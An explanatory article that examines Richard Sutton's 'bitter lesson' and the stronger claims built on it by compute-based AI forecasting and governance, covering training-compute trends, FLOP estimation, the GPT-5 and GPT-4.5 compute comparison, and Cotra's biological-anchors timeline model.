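# The bitter lesson as a premise of compute-based AI forecasting and governance

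## What did the bitter lesson say, and what stronger claims were built on it?

The "bitter lesson" is a generalisation about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that, in the long run, methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on what researchers know about a problem. Richard Sutton (2019) named the idea in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of just over a thousand words. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work.

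Sutton was writing for researchers choosing what to work on. Forecasters and policy writers later relied on a stronger claim, that computing power is the decisive input to AI. Some used it to estimate when machines would match people. Others proposed pursuing AI policy goals through chips and data centres, an approach called compute governance. Both projects depend on premises that Sutton's essay does not contain.

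### The argument of March 2019

Sutton began with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treated this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Because research projects are short, researchers tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, and the obvious way to improve a program on a fixed budget is to add human expertise. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot.

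Sutton described the history in four steps. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. Later the system plateaus, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Finally, a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search (trying out many possible moves or solutions) or learning (adjusting a program from data or experience). The success is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost. Sutton's examples were computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

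Sutton conceded that building in human knowledge need not conflict with relying on computation, but wrote that in practice it does, for three reasons. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other, they become attached to the approach they have already worked on, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale. The last reason is technical, but the first two concern researchers' behaviour, so the lesson is partly sociological.

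Sutton had held the view for years before he wrote the essay. His slides *Creating Human-level AI*, which predate the success of the Go program AlphaGo, contrast "design", where people engineer a machine to work the way they think their own minds work, with "meta-design", where they supply general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. In an August 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalled giving a talk on the lesson a year before the essay. He said the lesson came from his long experience of symbolic AI, the tradition of hand-written rules and logic, and was not a response to anything happening in 2019.

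### Compute, FLOP and scaling laws

In AI, "compute" means the computation used to build or run a system, and also the hardware that supplies it. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous work. People usually compare numbers this large by order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

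A model uses compute at two stages. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs fit the data better. Training compute is the number of operations this takes, usually counting only the final training run and not experiments or failed attempts. Inference compute is the number of operations needed to run the finished model, including any reasoning it produces before it answers.

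A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, its size and the amount of data it is trained on. The best-known ones describe large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. These formulas are power laws. The simplest version is E = k × C^(−a), where E is the error, C is the compute, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs.

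If a is 0.05, roughly the value researchers have found for language models, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Another factor of ten brings the error down to 79 per cent of its original value. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. Each further 11 per cent cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before, which is affordable only if compute keeps getting cheaper or budgets keep growing. Fuller versions of the formula add a minimum error that no amount of compute removes. The error is also only a measure of how well a model predicts text, and one cannot tell from the formula alone which tasks a model can do once the error has fallen by a tenth.

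### A thesis with several authors

Sutton's essay contains no scaling law, and it was one of several sources of the new thinking. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) had already charted the growth of training compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had also written an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he wrote it in 2017 and that the thesis of Sutton's later essay was "basically the same". The memo may have been written in 2018, since Amodei also remembered that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, had just come out, and OpenAI released it in June of that year, but both dates are earlier than Sutton's essay.

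Amodei's summary of the memo resembles Sutton's argument in saying that clever new techniques do not matter very much and that only a few things do. He recalled listing seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two concerning numerical stability. Compute is one of the seven, while two others concern data, which for a language model is mostly text that people wrote. Amodei counted broad human data among the things that matter, whereas Sutton later came to see relying on it as the dependence on human knowledge that he had warned against.

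Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Anthropic and Johns Hopkins University, went further than either of them. His slides, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, describe AI progress as "driven predominantly by increasing resource inputs". Sutton had been more cautious about how much of the progress to credit to each cause. Synced (2017), a technology news site, reported a talk in which he called better hardware "at least half the reason" for progress in AI.

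### Three claims the essay does not make

Researchers mostly kept to the essay's original use. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) called it "biblical text" in the circles that build leading language models. He wrote that people there ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would automatically benefit from added computation, before deciding to pursue it. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Its author doubts that many language researchers hold the hard reading.

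Compute-based forecasting and governance rely mainly on three more specific claims, all of which a person could reject while accepting everything in Sutton's essay. The first is that training compute is a good measure of how capable a model is (the proxy claim). The second is that enough compute with roughly known methods would produce human-level AI (the sufficiency claim). The third is that nobody can reach the frontier of AI without very large amounts of compute (the bottleneck claim).

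The proxy claim goes further than Sutton, who compared families of methods over decades. A regulator who wants to rank two models from the same year by their training FLOP has to assume that the two developers' methods are about equally good, or know how to correct for the difference. The regulator also has to assume that error falls regularly with compute and that lower error brings more useful ability. Amodei offered some support for this. He told Patel that Anthropic sees scores on a wide variety of tasks, including mathematics contests, rise in step with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, so the regularity extends beyond predicting text.

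The proxy claim also assumes that most of a system's ability comes from training compute, whereas Sutton's lesson covers both search and learning. His own first example doesn't fit that assumption: Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by massive search during play, and Sutton remarked that learning had little to do with it. In today's terms, almost all of its compute was inference compute, and its training FLOP count would have been close to zero.

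The sufficiency claim goes further than Sutton's essay, even though he wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Leveraging computation requires a method, and in his fourth step the winning method differs from the one in use. In his account, speech recognition improved once massive computation was available and somebody had found a way to use it well. The essay gives no FLOP requirement and no date. To reach the sufficiency claim from there, a writer must add an estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires, a reason to think present methods will keep improving up to that point, and an assumption that they will have enough data or experience to learn from.

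Sutton did give dates in older slides, which put the chance of human-level AI at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, with a 10 per cent chance that it never comes. The next slide showed a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the computer power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. The order of the slides suggests that hardware shaped the estimate, but Sutton called the numbers an educated guess and offered no calculation. Another chart in the slides extended the steady improvement of Go programs to a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, about nine years before that date, with a new combination of search and deep neural networks.

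When Synced asked Sutton whether hardware or software would be more critical by 2030, he said that strong AI depends on algorithms as well as cheap hardware (*Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton*, 2017). Even if adequate hardware exists in 2030, he said, the smartest researchers might need ten more years to catch up. His view has changed little since. In July 2026 he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he expects AGI (AI able to do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) to take perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years, because nobody can yet build the architecture he has in mind.

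Amodei's position is much closer to the sufficiency claim. He gave a 90 per cent chance of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and corporate turmoil, and partly about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel, though he was almost certain that there was a reliable path to those too.

The bottleneck claim is the furthest from Sutton's essay. Sutton did not discuss who owns the chips, and his argument rests on compute getting cheaper for everyone, which fits poorly with policies that depend on chips being scarce. Falling prices alone would let more and more people afford any fixed level of ability. The bottleneck claim therefore also requires that the frontier move up at least as fast as prices fall, and that there be no cheaper route to it. Company spending makes the first premise plausible.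 Fortune (2026) reported that the largest data-centre operators were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that Amodei thought even a slight miscalculation in such spending could sink Anthropic.

Sutton is betting against the second addition. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. He told Sequoia Capital that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so the goal amounts to running the system on 2,000 watts now. Javed said that with current technology, just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Oak Lab has not demonstrated that the plan works, but Sutton plainly does not think the bitter lesson commits him to giant data centres.

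### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people who cite the essay regard large language models as its best confirmation, but Sutton's view is more divided. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, he replied that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He said that adding more of this knowledge improves the models and feels good, which is how his four-step story begins. He expected the story to end as usual, with systems that learn from their own experience overtaking systems that learn from people.

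Patel asked why researchers could not start from a language model and add learning from experience on top. Sutton answered that nothing forbids it in principle, and that researchers could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too. In practice, he said, this had always turned out badly, and he speculated that the cause was people becoming locked into their first approach. His case against language models therefore rests on the same historical pattern as the essay, and a sceptic may reasonably ask whether a pattern drawn from a handful of fields will hold in the next one.

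The large laboratories' current practice makes the sceptic's question harder to dismiss. Amodei says they already run reinforcement learning on top of models trained on human text, and that the gains follow the same kind of curve as before. When Patel raised this point, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. Amodei granted that it is "a genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words and people do not, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

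Part of the disagreement is about whose knowledge the bitter lesson covers. Sutton's 2019 warning concerned researchers who build their own understanding of a domain into a program. The builders of language models do little of that, but they train their models on an enormous body of text that other people wrote. A post in ICLR Blogposts calls this the loophole in the lesson. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, but people have to write the text that language models train on.

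The supply of human text for training is limited. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used the whole stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), between 2026 and 2032. Developers have turned to synthetic data, which is text produced by models. Sutton objects that any program that generates such data describes a world far smaller than the real one, and Javed adds that people still have to decide which data are worth generating. The Next Web points out that the objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers.

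Sutton's later statements about language models have been similarly mixed. In May 2026 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach supersedes them, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He admitted there that he had no large-scale examples of his own alternative, because it needs a reliable way for networks to learn new things without losing old ones. In August he told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and called them an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He also corrected a common misreading of the lesson by saying that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

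The lesson is therefore less useful to forecasters than the essay's reputation suggests. It holds if language models keep improving as compute grows, and Sutton told Patel that it also holds if something that learns from experience replaces them. Because it fits both outcomes, it can't be used to predict whether present methods will reach human level, and the sufficiency claim depends on whether they will. Sutton himself gives it little weight as a law about the future. When Patel asked whether it would still apply once AI systems do the research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70.

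## How did counting training compute become a way to track AI progress?

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute* in May 2018, ten months before Sutton's essay. They estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, including the image classifier AlexNet (2012) and the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017), and plotted it against time. The compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

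Cheaper chips explained only part of this growth. Amodei and Hernandez mainly credited researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

Amodei and Hernandez chose to track compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two drivers of AI progress they named, better algorithms and more data, are difficult to track. They also thought compute was informative, because more of it seemed to improve performance predictably within many domains. But they conceded that important breakthroughs still came from modest amounts of compute, and that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

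### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so trackers estimate it. The more accurate method is to count operations. For a language model, the usual formula is C = 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of six.

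In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other main method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large public database of AI models, utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent. When OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics chips for five or six days, the estimates differed by less than 10 per cent. Neither method adjusts for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

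When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses that curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. These estimates depend on the proxy claim being true, so they can't be used as evidence for it, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them when studying how scores depend on compute.

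Epoch AI's training compute estimates for some prominent models rely on indirect evidence. Its figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is based partly on the model's benchmark scores. Its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which means the 90 per cent interval extends about thirtyfold in either direction.

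### 123 systems and three trends

In February 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presented a much larger count, covering 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Systems from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those. The learning requirement excludes programs that succeed by search alone, although Sutton's lesson covers both search and learning.

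"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21 months (95 per cent interval 17 to 29), which is close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months (4 to 9) for systems of ordinary scale.

Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of 16 "large-scale" systems that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. These used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the ordinary systems of their day, and their compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months (range 8 to 17 months). Sevilla and colleagues attributed the jump to large companies' budgets. They thought the slower growth might be noise, or might come from the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, or big models that companies had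 kept secret.

The paper did well enough that the volunteers who wrote it founded a non-profit, Epoch AI, to continue the work, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,700 models.

### How the choice of systems shapes the trend

Between the two studies, Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth in training compute had stalled around the time OpenAI published its chart. As Sevilla and colleagues summarise his result, GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have taken several hundred times as much.

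The two results are compatible, because AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of OpenAI's period, where it makes the line steeper, and at the start of Lyzhov's, where it makes the line flatter. It was also unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. To see how much the grouping mattered, they split their own data at AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and got these doubling times:

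| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (31 systems) | 4.5 months (62 systems) |
| Ordinary | 4.5 months (24 systems) | 4.2 months (47 systems) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months (7 systems) | 8.7 months (15 systems) |

The trend for ordinary systems hardly changes, while the doubling time for large-scale ones almost triples. Sevilla and colleagues therefore preferred to describe two trends, which OpenAI and Lyzhov had mixed together. But they had picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chosen a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. Other reasonable cut-offs moved the large-scale doubling time only from about 10 to 12 months, which is reassuring, but Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

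They also excluded a few systems trained with unusually little compute but kept those trained with unusually much, because they wanted to study the models that push the field forward. The excluded systems often came from newer domains, such as poker. They found no consistent trend among systems that play games, the domain of two of Sutton's four examples (chess and Go), and the interval around their growth estimate included zero.

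These choices greatly affect any forecast that extends the trend. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, and about 67-fold if it doubles every 9.9 months.

### From scaling laws to a "quantifiable proxy"

By themselves, these trends don't show that AI has become more capable. Sevilla and colleagues connect them to capabilities in two sentences of their introduction. They first write that various researchers have highlighted a relationship between AI capabilities and the scaling of models, citing Sutton's essay and five technical papers, including the best-known study of scaling laws for language models. From this they conclude that "compute can be seen as a quantifiable proxy for the progress of ML research" (ML is machine learning).

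The citations support a narrower claim, that compute predicts error well when the method stays the same. To find a scaling law, researchers typically train one kind of model at many sizes on one kind of data and record how the error falls. In a dataset that spans seventy years and includes vision, translation and Go, the method changes constantly. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of training compute, but AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, while GPT-3 can write an essay, so knowing how much compute they used doesn't help much in comparing their abilities.

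Sutton's essay deals with changes of method but gives no unit of progress. Treating growth in compute as a measure of progress requires the extra premise that each doubling marks a similar step forward. Sevilla and colleagues do not test this premise, since they chart compute against publication date, not performance. In their conclusion, they hope their work will help others understand how much of recent progress came from scale, but using compute as a proxy for progress already assumes part of the answer.

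The researchers clearly chose compute in large part because it was easy to measure. Their abstract calls it "the most readily quantified factor", and Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) had called it "probably the easiest input" to estimate. A note in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, explains that they counted only the final training run "primarily due to measurability", because developers rarely report how much compute they use for experiments.

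Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores correlate with training compute even across models with different designs and data, although compute predicts scores better within one family of models. When Epoch infers compute from scores, it tries to compare only models whose algorithms are about equally efficient. Training compute is therefore a fairly safe proxy for capability among similar models from the same period, but a much weaker one across the decades that the 2022 charts cover.

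Another objection, raised in Ben Garfinkel's AI Impacts essay *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, is that OpenAI's data describe only the projects with the most resources. If progress depends more on the computing power that a typical talented researcher can use, the record-breaking runs imply relatively little about the future.

### The frontier in 2026

The headline trend has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months. The slower ten-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues found among large-scale systems has not persisted.

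The cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of that growth therefore comes from higher spending, and a smaller part from the falling price of computation on which Sutton built his argument. Training compute is also growing faster than supply, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises only 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs can outgrow supply for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. They have room to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

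But the fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the most capable models. *AI models*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The broader category of "notable" models also depends partly on compute, because Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists a training cost above $1 million as one way to qualify.

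In 2025, it became obvious that the largest models were not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as programming. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

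Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made extra post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and required about a hundredth as much additional compute.

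In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer that might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that this tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and that its size varies between benchmarks.

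OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, experimental compute and post-training data to do so under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that increasing size alone had already produced disappointing results. In it, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

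GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold every year, it would have increased more than fiftyfold over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its best rivals. A regulator or forecaster who used training FLOP to rank the capabilities of 2025's models would have put several in the wrong order.

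Test scores have also started rising faster, which the compute trend doesn't reflect. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI describes the growth in training compute since 2020 with a single rate.

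Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Further gains would then require bigger training runs again. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The prediction appears to have been right. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. This score supports the view that increasing scale still improves performance, but it does not isolate the effect of compute, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research as well as large investments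 in pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### What the count for one run leaves out

A developer uses most of its research compute before the final run begins, on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, for periods between mid-2024 and late 2025. These figures are uncertain, and they measure spending rather than FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP may be higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

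The compute left out of the published count can rise while the count itself falls. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Denain and Wu point out that, because final training runs account for a small share of development compute, a competitor who already knows which ideas work could copy a model for a fraction of what it cost to develop.

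It is also getting harder to separate one model's training from another's. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's count should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Including it could raise the total by orders of magnitude. GPT-6 Astra raises a similar problem, because OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training.

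Counts of training compute exclude inference compute, which is used to run a model after training. Amodei and Hernandez observed in 2018 that most neural-network computation was already used to run models, but a model of that time generally used a fixed amount of computation for each answer. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by running for longer, and the same trained model can power one agent or thousands, with no change in its training FLOP.

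In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Demand appears to be rising even faster, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI has also begun to track more than single training runs. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

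## How do timeline models turn compute into a date?

Extending the trend in training compute gives an amount of FLOP for each future year. To turn this into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must also estimate how much compute such a system would take, and assume that this amount would be enough. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from AGI, although later writers often treat the two as close.

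Cotra's draft, usually called Biological Anchors, splits the problem into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that much. The draft grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, one of them Dario Amodei, though Cotra stresses that the conclusions are her own.

### Six anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no past run to measure. Instead, she asked how much computation went into producing the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's "training", so she worked through six possibilities, which she called anchors. The table gives her median estimate for each, with the weights Epoch AI reports in its 2022 summary of the draft.

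| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | Network as fast as a brain, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
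| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which are Cotra's own judgement.

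The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10^24 FLOP. That is about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra raised the figure to 10^27 because 2020 algorithms were crude compared with human learning. She then raised it to 10^28 because developers had already come close to the lower amounts without producing anything transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode worm.

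Most of the weight, 65 per cent, rests on the three neural-network anchors. Here Cotra did not ask what the brain's training cost. She asked what it would cost to train an artificial network of similar power, using the formula

T = F × H × K × P^α

where T is the training compute and F is the FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from existing models. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

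Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She supposed such a model would need 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10^9 parameters and an hour of play before each useful piece of feedback. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training would take about 6.5 × 10^10 hour-long episodes. At 3,600 seconds per episode and 10^11 FLOP per second, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She thought this explained why nobody had built such a model.

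Ajeya Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs might be less efficient. She then used the fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

### The horizon problem

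Cotra called the horizon length, the delay before a model in training gets feedback on its choices, her biggest source of uncertainty. Training compute rises in proportion to this delay, which is almost zero for predicting the next word but might be years for learning to run a research programme.

Cotra saw a good case for short horizons in much ordinary work. A developer could train a customer-service model on ordinary text and then on call transcripts, and most of the right replies would depend only on what the customer had just said. She thought such models could probably automate, or make far more efficient, over 5 per cent of human labour by economic value. But GPT-3's training data was equivalent to about 3,000 years of human reading, and the model was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra inferred that a transformative model would have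 to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

Researchers had not managed to write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand. Cotra expected them to train a model to learn instead, much as evolution had selected animals that learned well. Evolution's feedback came once a generation, after months or years, so she took that interval as a natural default for the horizon.

She also listed ways around the problem. People could reward behaviour that usually has good results later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. The average horizon depends heavily on how well such shortcuts work. In one simple model of mixed training, Cotra gave a fixed share of the data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remained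 to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon was 15 minutes with a share of 80 per cent, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, with a share of 20 per cent.

The genome anchor offers another way to lower the estimate of training compute. Evolution searched among genomes rather than directly among possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. A network with one parameter per byte would have about 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's brain-sized network, and so would need much less data. Cotra was sceptical. She argued that if the idea were right, a model that learned new games as quickly as people do should have cost only a couple of million dollars to train, and nobody had produced one.

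### From a requirement to a year

Having combined the anchors into one probability distribution, Cotra forecast what developers could afford. According to Epoch AI, she made three projections:

- Algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
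- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest country.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress was deliberately conservative, since most measurements in particular domains showed faster progress. The spending limit was based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

For each year, the model compares the compute a developer could buy with the distribution of compute required. The probability that the developer could buy enough was about 8 per cent for 2030, 47 per cent for 2050 and 78 per cent for 2100. It passed 50 per cent in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. Later events have counted against that date, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

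The probability stays well below certainty through 2100 because compute growth slows once spending and hardware reach their limits. If the evolution anchor is right, or if every anchor is too low, the required compute may not be available this century.

### Davidson's effective compute

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra had written hers. His main subject was takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from doing a substantial part of human mental work to doing all of it. To calculate this, he put better algorithms and more computation on a single scale:

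effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to 2020. If 2025 algorithms get ten times as much out of each FLOP as 2020 algorithms did, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude per year add.

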